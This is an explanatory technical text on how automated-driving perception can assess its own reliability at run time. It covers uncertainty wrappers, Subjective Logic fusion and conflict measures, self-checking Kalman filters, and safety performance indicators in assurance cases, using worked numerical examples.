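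Conformal prediction, a related method, outputs a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compares the two methods and reports that wrappers gave more reliable error estimates for single labels, while combining the methods produced the best sets. DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification from January 2024, uses wrappers as an example of how to meet its requirements, according to Fraunhofer IESE, which helped write it.

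### Wrappers for a series of images

A car usually sees a traffic sign in several successive images and can take a majority vote among the network's answers. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) tested this on series of ten images with artificial rain, darkness, dirt and other defects. Voting reduced the average error rate from 7.9% to 5.6%, and the error rate at the tenth image was 3.7%.

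The vote needs its own error estimate. Multiplying the estimates for the single images, which would turn three estimates of 10% into 0.1%, is correct only if the errors are independent. They may not be, because dirt on a sign can mislead the network in all three images.

Groß and colleagues instead built a second decision tree that also considers the history of the series:

- the share of answers that agree with the vote
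- the number of images so far
- the number of different answers
- the summed certainty of the answers that agree

They compared it with simpler rules. Lower values are better in both columns. Overconfidence is the part of the Brier score that comes from understated errors.

| Error estimate for the vote | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the latest image | 0.0498 | 0.00004 |
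| Product of all estimates | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Highest estimate | 0.0588 | below 0.000001 |
| Lowest estimate | 0.0481 | 0.0002 |
| Wrapper with the history | 0.0356 | 0 |

The share of agreeing answers and their summed certainty were enough to achieve the best score. In 66% of cases, the wrapper could state with 99.9% confidence that the error rate was at most 0.72%.

That confidence level depends on how many independent cases were used to set each bound. Groß and colleagues set the bounds with images from only 392 series, each showing one sign. They repeated each series in 28 artificial settings and took ten images from every repetition, for almost 110,000 images in total. A bound that treats these images as independent can be too low for signs the network has never seen, although the wrapper showed no overconfidence on a test set of another 392 series.

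## Combining several self-assessments

Several monitors usually check the same detector, and each produces its own opinion, but the car needs a single opinion to act on. Subjective Logic offers several fusion operators for combining them. The right one depends mainly on whether the opinions are based on separate evidence or the same evidence.

Suppose monitor A has recorded 9 passes and 1 failure, and monitor B has recorded 2 passes and 6 failures. With W = 2 and a = 0.5, A's opinion (belief, disbelief, uncertainty mass) is (0.75, 0.08, 0.17), and B's is (0.20, 0.60, 0.20). Their projected probabilities are 0.83 and 0.30.

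### Adding or averaging the evidence

Cumulative fusion adds the counts. A and B together have 11 passes and 7 failures, which gives (0.55, 0.35, 0.10) and a projected probability of 0.60. Averaging fusion takes the mean of the counts, 5.5 passes and 3.5 failures, which gives (0.50, 0.32, 0.18) and a projected probability of 0.59.

If both monitors use the same base rate, the car can also calculate these results directly from the opinions. For cumulative fusion:

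b = (b₁·u₂ + b₂·u₁)/K, d = (d₁·u₂ + d₂·u₁)/K, u = u₁·u₂/K, where K = u₁ + u₂ − u₁·u₂

For averaging fusion:

b = (b₁·u₂ + b₂·u₁)/(u₁ + u₂), d = (d₁·u₂ + d₂·u₁)/(u₁ + u₂), u = 2·u₁·u₂/(u₁ + u₂)

*Categories of Belief Fusion* (Jøsang, 2018) recommends cumulative fusion for independent sources and averaging fusion for sources that share their evidence. Jurors, for example, all hear the same testimony, so adding another juror does not add evidence.

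### Three operators for other situations

Weighted fusion also averages the evidence, but it weights each source by 1 − u. This matters when a monitor has no evidence yet, for instance because no pedestrian has appeared in its field of view. Averaging A with such a monitor halves A's counts and raises the uncertainty mass from 0.17 to 0.29, whereas weighted fusion leaves A's opinion unchanged.

Belief constraint fusion extends Dempster's rule, the combination rule of Dempster–Shafer theory, to opinions with base rates. It multiplies every part of one opinion by every part of the other. Belief in one opinion contradicts disbelief in the other, so the operator discards their products and scales up the remaining products until they add up to 1. For A and B, it discards 47% of the total. The operator suits sources that cannot be wrong, such as friends stating which films they are willing to watch.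 Monitors can be wrong, so this operator is rarely the right choice for self-assessments.

Consensus and compromise fusion keeps what the sources agree on and turns their contradictions into vague belief, which supports "one of these" without choosing. Van der Heijden, Kopp and Kargl (2018), in *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic*, suggest it for cases such as doctors with different specialities who propose different diagnoses. It works in three steps:

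1. It takes the smaller of the two beliefs and the smaller of the two disbeliefs as the consensus. For A and B, these are 0.20 and 0.08.
2. It multiplies what is left of each opinion by the other's uncertainty mass and keeps the product as belief or disbelief. It also multiplies A's remaining belief (0.55) by B's remaining disbelief (0.52) and assigns the product to "passes or fails".
3. It scales the results of step 2 so that everything adds up to 1.

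For a yes-or-no question, "passes or fails" covers every possibility, so this part becomes uncertainty mass.

| Operator | Suitable for | b | d | u | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | Independent evidence | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Averaging | Shared evidence, every source counts | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Weighted | Shared evidence, sources without evidence don't count | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
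| Constraint | Sources that cannot be wrong | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| Consensus and compromise | Conflicting experts | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.58 |

(The last row adds up to 1.01 because of rounding.)

Only consensus and compromise fusion produces a large uncertainty mass from the conflict. But an uncertainty mass of 0.44 normally means fewer than three checks, and A and B have made 18. A car that used this operator could not distinguish a need for more evidence from a broken monitor.

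Jøsang regards the multi-source version of this operator as complex and proposes a simpler substitute, which applies weighted fusion and then turns conflicting beliefs into vague ones. For a yes-or-no question, the substitute gives the same result as weighted fusion, so it would not reveal the conflict between A and B.

### Measuring the conflict separately

Suppose two other monitors have recorded 6 passes and 4 failures, and 5 passes and 3 failures. Cumulative fusion again gives 11 passes and 7 failures, and so the same opinion as for A and B. But both of these monitors' records indicate that the detector is mediocre, whereas A's record indicates that it works well and B's that it mostly fails. The fused opinion does not show this difference, so the car has to report the conflict as a separate number.

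For a yes-or-no question, the degree of conflict from the roadside unit's map test simplifies to:

DC = |P₁ − P₂| · (1 − u₁)(1 − u₂)

For A and B, this is 0.53 × 0.83 × 0.80 = 0.36. For the two monitors that agree, it is 0.01.

A degree of conflict of 0.36 deserves attention because, if both monitors' checks had the same pass rate, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. Monitor B might be faulty, or it might have been checking the detector on a harder stretch of road. Jøsang, Ivanovska and Muller (2015), in *Trust Revision for Conflicting Sources*, point out that sources can also conflict when they have observed a changing system at different times.

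However, the degree of conflict does not show whether a disagreement is statistically significant. If one monitor has recorded two passes and another two failures, their degree of conflict is 0.13, but with so few checks the difference could easily be due to chance. Two monitors with pass rates of 90% and 80% over 1,000 checks each have a degree of only 0.10, even though chance would almost never produce that gap. A car that raises an alarm above a fixed threshold between these two values would react to the first pair and miss the second, which matters more.

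### Discounting an unreliable monitor

If engineers know that a monitor is unreliable, they can apply trust discounting to its opinion before fusing it. The car holds a second opinion about whether the monitor is reliable, and the projected probability of that opinion, p, becomes the discount factor. In the version that Jøsang and colleagues use:

b′ = p·b, d′ = p·d, u′ = 1 − p·(b + d)

Suppose monitor B's verdicts were right in 7 of 10 test cases, so p is 0.67. Discounting changes B's opinion from (0.20, 0.60, 0.20) to (0.13, 0.40, 0.47), which corresponds to 2.3 checks instead of 8. Cumulative fusion with A then gives (0.67, 0.19, 0.14) and a projected probability of 0.74, compared with 0.60 without discounting.

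Other versions use a different factor. In the traffic-sign example, Herd and Burton multiplied by the belief in the source instead of the projected probability. An untested monitor then has no influence, whereas with the projected probability and a base rate of 0.5 it keeps half its belief and disbelief. *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (Griebel, Müller and colleagues, 2020) uses a fixed factor to weaken old evidence.

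Discounting also limits how much evidence a monitor can contribute. The uncertainty mass cannot fall below 1 − p, so the monitor counts for at most W·p/(1 − p) checks. With W = 2 and p = 0.9, that is 18 checks, even if the monitor has made a million. The alternative, used in *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty*, is to scale the counts, so that 1,000 checks would count as 900. A limit makes sense if the monitor tends to repeat the same mistake, because more checks would not correct it, but scaling makes more sense if its mistakes are random.

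A monitor that is nearly always wrong is informative, because the car could reverse its verdicts, but both methods treat an unreliable source as uninformative. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) mentions an operator by Bhuiyan and Jøsang that turns disbelief from a distrusted source into belief. Choosing among these versions is difficult because, as Jøsang and colleagues concede, trust discounting lacks a benchmark for comparing and validating models.

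The car can also use conflict to revise its trust in the monitors. Jøsang and colleagues move part of the belief and uncertainty mass in each trust opinion to disbelief. The share moved equals the degree of conflict multiplied by a revision factor, which is larger for the source with the higher uncertainty mass. Suppose the car trusts A and B equally, with the opinion (0.8, 0, 0.2) and p = 0.90. After discounting, the degree of conflict between the monitors' opinions is 0.26. Revision lowers the trust in A to 0.79 and in B to 0.78. The two reductions are almost equal because the car can't tell from the conflict alone which monitor is wrong.

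In a simulation, Jøsang and colleagues measured the correlation between the size of a source's revision and the error in its advice. When one source was right 10% of the time and the other 90%, the correlation was 0.77 for the bad source and −0.05 for the good one, so revisions to the good source were slightly counterproductive. Revision therefore works best when the other monitor is healthy, which the car usually can't determine in advance.

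### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a software error enters monitor A's opinion twice, and the car fuses the two copies cumulatively. The result is 18 passes and 2 failures. The uncertainty mass falls from 0.167 to 0.091, and the chance that the detector's true success rate is below 0.8 appears to fall from 32% to 18%, even though the car has no new evidence. Averaging fusion would have left the opinion unchanged.

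The duplication is usually partial. One monitor might measure blur and another might check the physical height of each box, but both use the same camera, so a dirty lens can cause errors in both. Two of the roadside unit's four tests had a similar weakness because they relied on the unit's own data. Networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistakes. If that data includes no pedestrians at night, both networks may miss them.

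Two monitors can disagree without being independent. Jøsang gives the example of two people watching the same coloured balls, one of whom is colour-blind. They sometimes report different colours, but their evidence is the same.

Averaging avoids double counting, but it discards evidence that is new. Ten independent monitors with A's record would together justify an uncertainty mass of 0.02, but averaging would leave it at 0.17. Ouattara and colleagues chose averaging for PaTAS because cumulative fusion pushes the uncertainty mass towards zero in neurons with many inputs. With 100 inputs at u = 0.5 each, the uncertainty mass would fall to 0.01. Averaging removes this effect of a network's width, but it does not measure how much of the evidence is shared.

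Engineers have several ways to handle partial overlap:

- They can average the monitors that share a sensor and then add the results from different sensors. If A and B share a camera and a radar monitor has 8 passes and 2 failures, this gives 13.5 passes and 5.5 failures.
- They can estimate the overlap. If N monitors are equally reliable and their results have a correlation of ρ, they are worth N/(1 + (N − 1)·ρ) independent monitors. Multiplying the average evidence by this number gives cumulative fusion for ρ = 0 and averaging for ρ = 1. Two monitors with ρ = 0.5 count as 1.33. Estimating ρ requires labelled drives on which both monitors ran.
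- They can subtract known shared evidence. *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* calls this fission, and Griebel and colleagues call it unfusion.

Subtraction works well if two opinions started from the same test result. Suppose A and B both include 19 passes and 1 failure from the same pre-release test, in addition to their own checks. Adding their evidence counts that test twice and gives 49 passes and 9 failures, with a projected probability of 0.83. *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* describes how to remove one copy of the shared opinion, which leaves 30 passes and 8 failures and a projected probability of 0.78. The effect of a dirty lens can't be subtracted this way, because no separate opinion records it.

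None of these methods corrects a mistake that all the monitors make. If all the monitors fail to flag the same missed pedestrians, every fusion operator will return an opinion that is too favourable, so the car needs a check that does not fail for the same reasons as the monitors.

### Zadeh's example against Dempster's rule

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, published the best-known objection to Dempster's rule in 1984. In his example, two doctors examine a patient. One assigns a belief of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. Neither leaves any uncertainty mass.

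Dempster's rule multiplies the beliefs and discards every contradictory pair. The tumour is the only diagnosis in both opinions, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule scales this up to 1, so the combined opinion assigns full belief to a tumour that both doctors considered very unlikely. A car that combined two object classifiers this way could assign full belief to a label that both classifiers had scored as very unlikely.

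Cumulative, averaging and weighted fusion all give meningitis and concussion 0.495 each and the tumour 0.01. The substitute for consensus and compromise fusion, which Jøsang prefers here, gives 0.99 to "meningitis or concussion". This is reasonable until the doctors have done more tests.

The extreme result depends on the doctors' complete certainty. In a variation by Jøsang, the first doctor assigns 0.98 to meningitis and 0.01 to uncertainty, and the second assigns 0.90 to concussion and 0.09 to uncertainty. Dempster's rule then gives the tumour only 0.011 and meningitis 0.889. The car can therefore avoid the worst results by never using an opinion with u = 0, but the rule still discards most of the conflict.

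Jøsang argues that the rule is sound but that Zadeh applied it to the wrong problem. His example uses Zadeh's numbers for two friends choosing a film to see together. One gives the first film 0.99 and the second 0.01, and the other gives the third film 0.99 and the second 0.01. The rule selects the second film, which is the right answer because it is the only one both will accept.

This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it makes engineers responsible for choosing the right operator. Jøsang provides a series of questions to guide the choice, such as whether fusing two equal opinions should produce the same opinion. Jøsang supports this scheme with examples such as juries and cinema visits, but not with measurements of how often the fused opinions are correct.

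### The criticism by Dezert and colleagues

In *Can we trust subjective logic for information fusion*, Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues (2014) advise against using Subjective Logic for fusion and make three objections relevant here.

The first objection is that the cumulative formula leaves the product of the two beliefs, b₁·b₂, out of its numerator, whereas Dempster's rule adds it to the combined belief. Dezert and colleagues call this omission illogical because both sources support the same statement.

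Jøsang derives the cumulative fusion formula by adding evidence, which is correct for estimating a success rate. Two independent monitors that have each recorded 9 passes and 1 failure have together recorded 18 passes and 2 failures, so the best estimate should stay close to 0.90. Cumulative fusion gives 0.86, while Dempster's rule gives 0.94, which is higher than the pass rate either monitor observed.

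The objection is stronger when the statement is a single fact, such as "this box contains a person". If two independent sources each put the probability at 90%, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives 99%. Cumulative fusion would stay near 90% however many sources agreed. Jøsang recommends it for combining fingerprint, voice and face recognition to identify a person, although a person's identity is also a single fact. For the emergency brake, cumulative fusion is therefore suitable for estimating the detector's reliability, but much less so for deciding what is in the road.

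The second objection concerns base rates. Dezert and colleagues take the base rate to be the share of possible outcomes that a statement covers, so two sources with different base rates must be using different sets of outcomes, and fusing them makes no sense. Later work on Subjective Logic treats the base rate as a prior probability, which two sources can reasonably disagree about. Cumulative fusion then averages the sources' base rates, weighted by evidence. Engineers can avoid the problem by giving all monitors of one detector the same base rate.

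The third objection is that Jøsang had published three different formulas linking opinions to Beta distributions. For monitor A, the 1997 version gives Beta(5.5, 1.5), with a mean of 0.79, and the 2003 version gives Beta(10, 2), with a mean of 0.83. A later book draft used a third formula, which matches the 2003 one only in special cases. Dezert and colleagues ask which one is correct.

Van der Heijden and colleagues reply that Jøsang's 2016 book settles this by defining one clear link. They consider the concerns sufficiently resolved, though they say the criticism deserves serious consideration. They also cite continued publication in the field as support, but this is evidence that researchers use the method, not that it is accurate. Part of the criticism remains valid, because different opinions can match the same Beta distribution, as with Beta(10, 2) earlier.

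### Fusing more than two sources

Cumulative fusion gives the same result in any order, since it only adds counts. Averaging does not. Suppose a third monitor, C, has recorded 1 pass and 9 failures:

| Order of averaging | P |
|---|---|
| A with B, then the result with C | 0.37 |
| B with C, then the result with A | 0.54 |
| All three at once | 0.44 |

In each pairwise calculation, the last monitor receives half of the total weight. A car that updated its estimate whenever a monitor reported could therefore reach different conclusions from the same evidence, depending on which report arrived last. Weighted fusion and consensus-and-compromise fusion also depend on the order in which reports are combined.

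Van der Heijden and colleagues solve this with formulas that take all the opinions at once. For weighted fusion, they prove that their formula equals an average of the evidence with each source weighted by 1 − u. Consensus and compromise fusion has no equivalent in counts, so they show only that the result is always a valid opinion and that it matches the original operator for two sources.

They also corrected earlier multi-source formulas for cumulative and averaging fusion, which divided by zero when at least two sources had u = 0 and another did not. The corrected formulas keep only the opinions with u = 0, because zero uncertainty mass represents infinite evidence. If an engineer enters a single opinion with u = 0 by hand, it will therefore override every monitor whose opinion is based on counted passes and failures.

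Uncertainty maximisation can cause a similar problem. It moves as much belief and disbelief as possible to the uncertainty mass without changing the projected probability. Jøsang recommends it for opinions about one-off events. Applied to the cumulative result for A and B, it changes (0.55, 0.35, 0.10) to (0.20, 0, 0.80), so 18 checks now count as half a check. If the car then added monitor C, C's ten checks would outweigh those 18. Van der Heijden and colleagues therefore apply this step only after fusing all the sources.

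In their example with three sources, the projected probability ranges from 0.67 to 0.78 across six operators, while the uncertainty mass ranges from 0.08 to 0.56. The choice of operator thus affects how well supported the estimate appears much more than it affects the estimate.

According to *Evidence combination for a large number of sources* (Zhou, Martin and Pan, 2017), most combination rules for belief functions become unusable when there are many sources, either because the calculation is too complex or because the result gets stuck at an extreme such as total conflict. The conjunctive rule, which is Dempster's rule without the final scaling, has the second problem. If 50 monitors all give the same opinion as A, the rule assigns 99% of the total to conflict even though they agree completely. Each opinion contains a little disbelief, and the rule multiplies it by the other monitors' belief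 and counts the products as conflict, so conflict grows with every monitor added.

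## Updating the estimate over time

A car collects evidence about its detector while it drives, and cumulative fusion can add every new check to the total. But an estimate based on a large total reacts slowly when the detector gets worse, as does an opinion that starts from the full test counts.

Suppose the detector passes 90% of its checks in clear air and 50% in fog, and the car slows down when the projected probability P falls below 0.8. The car can estimate P from all its past checks or only from the most recent ones (a sliding window). The table assumes 1,000 checks in clear air before the fog begins, W = 2 and a = 0.5.

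| Checks counted | u | Checks in fog until P falls below 0.8, at average pass rates | Chance that P is below 0.8 in clear air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 20 | 0.09 | 4 | 13% |
| Last 100 | 0.02 | 24 | 0.2% |
| All | 0.002 | 332 | practically zero |

A window of 20 reacts almost at once, but it would also slow the car down about an eighth of the time in clear air. A longer window has fewer false alarms and a longer delay. One option is to keep a long history while the detector's behaviour stays the same and drop it when the behaviour changes, but this discards clear-air evidence that the car will need again when the fog lifts. CUBICS avoids that loss by storing a separate opinion for each situation, which works only if the car can identify the situation it is in.

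### How fast discounting forgets

The car can weaken old evidence a little at every step instead of cutting it off at a fixed age. Two methods for this look alike but behave very differently. The first multiplies the counts of passes and failures by 0.99 before adding each new check, and the second applies trust discounting with a factor of 0.99.

With decaying counts, the total evidence E settles where one new check replaces what the decay removes:

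E = 0.99·E + 1, so E = 100 and u = 2/102 = 0.02

For trust discounting, converting the weakened opinion back into counts gives a different equation:

E = 0.99·W·E/(W + 0.01·E) + 1

With W = 2, this settles at E = 13.7 and u = 0.13. An engineer who chose 0.99 to retain about 100 checks would retain only about 14.

This is because the amount of evidence depends on the uncertainty u, which is small when there is a lot of evidence. After 100 checks, u is 0.020. One discounting step raises it to 0.029, equivalent to only 66 checks. The same step reduces 10 checks' worth of evidence to 9.4. Discounting therefore hardly affects a weak opinion but quickly erodes a strong one. Once the totals have settled, an old check loses half its weight in 69 steps with decaying counts and in 9 steps with discounting. Retaining 100 checks' worth of evidence would require a discount factor of about 0.9998.

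Engineers must also decide whether to discount at every time step or only when a new check arrives. If the car meets no pedestrians for 100 steps and keeps discounting by 0.99, its 13.7 checks shrink to about 5, and P moves toward the base rate. This makes sense if the weather may have changed in the meantime, but on an empty motorway in steady weather it discards useful evidence.

### A tracking filter that checks itself

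The emergency brake relies on estimates of a pedestrian's position and motion. Cars often calculate these with a Kalman filter, which predicts an object's next position and then corrects the prediction with the next measurement. Engineers write the filter's equations by hand, so it is not a learned component, but its measurements can come from a learned detector. Measurements that repeatedly fall far from the filter's predictions are evidence that something is wrong with the detector or the filter.

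The filter calculates how far a measurement should typically fall from the prediction, based on assumptions about how noisy the sensor is and how much the object's speed can vary. Suppose it predicts a pedestrian 10 metres ahead, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and the detector reports 10.8 metres. The error is then 1.6 standard deviations. If the assumptions hold, these normalised errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

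Griebel and colleagues, at Ulm University, divide this curve into bins and count how many errors fall into each. Four bins with limits at −0.67, 0 and 0.67, for example, should each receive a quarter of the errors. If the real errors are three times as large as the filter assumes, 82% of them fall into the two outer bins. The method works as follows:

1. Each measurement adds one observation to a short-term opinion, which covers the last 35 measurements.
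2. When a measurement becomes too old for the short-term opinion, the method subtracts it there and adds it to a long-term opinion.
3. The method fuses the two opinions and calculates the degree of conflict between the result and the expected distribution. It reports this number together with the uncertainty mass of the fused opinion.
4. It also compares the short-term opinion with the long-term one. If their degree of conflict exceeds 0.25, it deletes the long-term opinion and starts a new one. Otherwise it discounts the long-term opinion by 0.99. After a reset, it waits at least 35 steps before it can reset again.

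A low degree of conflict means that the errors look as expected only if the uncertainty mass is also low, because the conflict is zero before any measurements are taken. After that, chance makes the bins uneven, so even a healthy filter shows some conflict. With four bins, 35 measurements and W = 4, the conflict would be about 0.09 for a healthy filter and about 0.26 for one whose errors are three times too large.

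The long-term opinion can hold less evidence than the short-term one. The prior weight W equals the number of bins here, so with ten bins, discounting by 0.99 at every step would limit the long-term evidence to about 27 measurements, compared with 35 in the short-term window.

### Noise jumps, drift and braking

Griebel and colleagues tested the method on a simulated object that two sensors measured along one line. They compared it with the usual consistency test, the normalised innovation squared (NIS), which averages the squared normalised errors over a window. For a single position, the average should be close to 1, and over 35 measurements it should lie between 0.59 and 1.52 in 95% of cases.

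In the first simulation, the sensor noise jumped at steps 105 and 210. The new measure and the NIS both detected the jumps after a short delay. The new measure changed more sharply and then stayed steadier, whereas the NIS briefly dipped while the fault was still present. The uncertainty mass rose at each jump because the new method had deleted its long-term opinion.

In the second, one sensor's noise drifted from 1 metre to 3 metres. The measure took about 40 steps to clearly separate this sensor from the healthy one, and the NIS stayed within its normal range for about as long. The uncertainty mass fell throughout, so the drift evidently never triggered a reset. When a change is slow, the short-term and long-term opinions can move together, so only discounting removes the outdated evidence.

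The third simulation changed the object's motion instead of the sensors. The object travelled at 35 metres per second, braked to 5 and later accelerated back to 35, while the filter assumed a constant speed. Both methods flagged the braking and the acceleration, and the new measure again showed sharper transitions. The mismatch between assumed and actual motion appeared in the results for both sensors, whereas the drift appeared in only one. A car could use that difference to distinguish a pedestrian who suddenly starts to run from a detector fault, but the comparison requires at least two sensors.

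Griebel and colleagues conclude that their method can compete with the NIS and is better in some respects. They compare the shapes of the curves but give no rates of missed faults or false alarms. Their main criticism of the classical tests is that these do not express their own statistical uncertainty. This is only partly fair, because the NIS test's 95% range widens with less data. For ten measurements it runs from 0.32 to 2.05, which is much wider than for 35.

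A better argument for the bins is that an average of squares can hide a fault. Suppose the normalised errors are centred on 0.8 instead of 0, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Their average square is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, which is the expected value in the NIS test. But the four bins would receive 1%, 8%, 33% and 58% of the errors instead of 25% each, so the conflict would be obvious.

### Missed detections, several sensors and several objects

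The 2020 method uses only the measurements that arrive, so when the detector stops reporting a pedestrian, the method has no error to put into a bin. *Self-Assessment for Single-Object Tracking in Clutter Using Subjective Logic* (2022) extends it to handle missed detections and clutter (measurements that come from no real object). A filter for these conditions must also assume a probability that the sensor detects the object and an average number of false measurements. The extended method checks these two assumptions separately from the measurement noise and also gives an overall assessment.

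The check on the detection probability is the most useful addition for a learned detector. Suppose the filter uses a detection probability of 0.9, but the detector reports a tracked pedestrian in only 21 of the last 35 images. The counting rule gives the opinion (0.57, 0.38, 0.05) and a projected probability of 0.59, and the degree of conflict with the assumed 0.9 is 0.29. The car thus gets evidence of misses without labels or a second sensor. The check works only for pedestrians the detector has already found at least once, and it cannot distinguish a miss from a person who has walked behind a van.

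The 2022 study also derives a formula for the conflict threshold, which the earlier work had set by hand at 0.25. In 200 simulated runs in bad weather, the extended method checked reliability better than the NIS in several respects.

*Online Performance Assessment of Multi-Sensor Kalman Filters Based on Subjective Logic* (Griebel, Heinzler and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to nonlinear filters, which can handle a turning car or a radar that measures angles. It also combined the assessments of several sensors into one for the whole filter. This combined assessment was competitive with tests that use the object's true position, which is not available to a car on the road.

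A tracker that follows several objects also has to match each measurement to an object, so one wrong match can disturb two tracks. Griebel, Dehler and colleagues (2024) developed a framework for this case in *Self-Assessment for Multi-Object Tracking Based on Subjective Logic*. They evaluated it in simulations and on KITTI, a public collection of sensor recordings from drives around Karlsruhe, and concluded that the method is relevant to real tracking. However, the KITTI recordings come from daytime drives in mostly good weather, so they hardly test the conditions in which a camera detector fails.

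In *Towards an Advanced Self-Monitoring Tracking Module*, Griebel, Scheible and colleagues (2024) no longer treat classical tests as rivals to Subjective Logic. They run statistical hypothesis tests on the tracker and then use Subjective Logic to reason about the results. This avoids the question of which method detects a single fault better, and uses opinions to combine findings, which they do well.

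### Safety performance indicators

Forgetting old evidence is harder to justify for a safety case, where the evidence comes from expensive tests before release. Engineers don't want to lose the results of a test of more than 2,000 traffic cones after a few minutes of driving, but they want to know quickly if those results no longer apply.

UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products such as self-driving cars, uses safety performance indicators, such as the one Herd and Heinemann use for missed traffic cones. Its lagging indicators count past harm or failures, such as accidents or interventions by a human driver. Its leading indicators, such as the number of low-confidence classifications, can give a warning before any harm or failure occurs.

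In a safety case without numbers, an indicator can only refute a claim or leave it unchanged. Months without a violation do not strengthen the claim until someone reviews it. Herd and Heinemann attach an opinion to each claim, so that a clean record can gradually strengthen the claim and a violation can weaken it by a specific amount.

Cumulative fusion, which adds the new counts to the old ones, can raise belief in a claim even when the new evidence includes a violation. Herd and Heinemann consider this unacceptable for a safety signal and deliberately depart from Bayesian updating. For example, suppose a claim has the opinion (0.861, 0.039, 0.1), and the indicator then holds in nine of ten camera frames. Cumulative fusion raises belief from 0.861 to 0.874 because the nine good frames reduce the uncertainty mass, and some of that mass becomes belief.

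### An immediate penalty for violations

After each ten-frame window, the rule uses cumulative fusion to combine the monitor's opinion about the indicator with the opinion about the claim. It then applies a penalty using an operator called the refuting challenger.

The operator comes from Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments*. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim in a safety case, and the 2025 work shows how to include defeaters when calculating belief, disbelief and uncertainty mass. In the run-time rule, the defeater is the violated indicator. Herd and Heinemann describe the penalty in words: it moves belief to disbelief in proportion to the belief that the indicator is violated, and it leaves the uncertainty mass unchanged. The simplest formula that matches this description is:

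b′ = b·(1 − d_SPI), d′ = d + b·d_SPI, u′ = u

Here d_SPI is the disbelief in the opinion about the indicator. A clean window has d_SPI = 0, so it brings no penalty, as the rule requires. (Using the projected probability instead would penalise clean windows as well, because their opinion still contains some uncertainty mass.)

For the cone detector, the test with 2,334 hits and 106 misses gives the opinion (0.956, 0.043, 0.001). Now suppose one frame in a window of ten violates the indicator. The window's opinion is (0.75, 0.083, 0.167). Fusion hardly changes the claim's belief, and the penalty then removes one twelfth of it:

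b′ = 0.956 × (1 − 0.083) = 0.876

The detector needs about 4,430 clean frames to bring belief back to 0.956, which takes just over seven minutes at ten frames per second. The penalty counts 195 old successes as failures, and only new successes can outweigh them.

Herd and Heinemann first add uncertainty mass to the claim's opinion to allow for doubts about the dataset, rather than starting from the full test result. This greatly shortens the recovery. If they raise the uncertainty mass to 0.1, the claim starts at the opinion (0.861, 0.039, 0.1) from the earlier example. One violation lowers its belief to 0.801, and two clean windows restore it. A claim with strong test evidence therefore loses about as much belief from a violation as a claim with weak evidence, but takes hundreds of times longer to recover.

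The recovery also depends on where the penalty moves the lost belief. If the penalty moved it to the uncertainty mass instead of disbelief, the claim based on the full test would still drop to 0.876, but 45 clean frames would restore it. However, the test of 2,440 cones would then count as only 23 observations.

### What the cone simulation demonstrated

Herd and Heinemann ran a YOLOv8 detector in the driving simulator CARLA. In one scene, the detector got several cones wrong, probably because they partly hid one another. Belief in the indicator fell, belief in the claim followed, and both recovered slowly. In another scene, which had no violations, belief grew steadily. A short night scene ended with a noticeable uncertainty mass because it had too few frames.

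The rule behaves as designed in these scenes, but the study does not compare the belief with an independent measure of the detector's safety, so it does not show whether a belief of 0.88 is the right response to one bad frame.

The claim's opinion also mixes test evidence counted in cones with evidence from the windows counted in frames. A detector that misses 30% of the cones in every frame would stay below the indicator's threshold of one half, so its windows would be clean and would strengthen a claim based on a recall of 95.7%.

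The rule assumes that the windows are independent, which is doubtful when several show the same row of cones. It also keeps old evidence at full weight indefinitely. Herd and Heinemann suggest discounting claims whose indicators rarely produce new data. For lagging indicators such as incident rates, they propose cumulative fusion at scheduled reviews, with an immediate penalty only if a review fails.

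### Comparison with Bayesian updating

The penalty makes a large difference if violations continue. Suppose every window contains exactly one violation, so the indicator holds in 90% of frames. Starting from the full cone test, the two methods give:

| Windows with one violation each | Belief with the penalty | Belief from adding counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.956 | 0.956 |
| 1 | 0.876 | 0.956 |
| 8 | 0.48 | 0.954 |
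| 100 | 0.03 | 0.940 |

Adding counts, the plain Bayesian method, is far too slow here. After 1,000 frames with a pass rate of 90%, the belief is still close to the test result. At the same pass rate, the rule with the penalty ends with almost complete disbelief and an uncertainty mass below 0.001. Its belief is closer to an alarm level and can't be read as a success rate, so multiplying it with the opinion about another component would give a meaningless result.

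The result also depends on how the frames are divided into windows. If 100 frames contain 10 violations, one in each of ten windows, belief drops from 0.956 to 0.41. If all 10 violations fall into the first window, belief ends at 0.19. If the engineer uses a single window of 100 frames, it ends at 0.86. Adding counts gives 0.954 in all three cases. A burst of violations may well deserve a stronger reaction than scattered ones, but the choice of window length should not change the result from 0.41 to 0.86.

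The cone detector's rule also handles false alarms poorly. Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, distinguishes three ways a defeater can affect a claim. Under the strict interpretation, any unresolved defeater refutes the claim. Under the deductive interpretation, a defeater lowers belief in the claim, and disproving it restores only the belief it removed. Under the eliminative interpretation, disproving a defeater adds extra belief. The cone detector's rule fits none of these exactly, because belief returns through clean frames whether or not anyone finds out why the violation happened. If an engineer discovered that a faulty reference position caused the violation, belief would return immediately under the deductive interpretation, but the current rule would still require thousands of clean frames.

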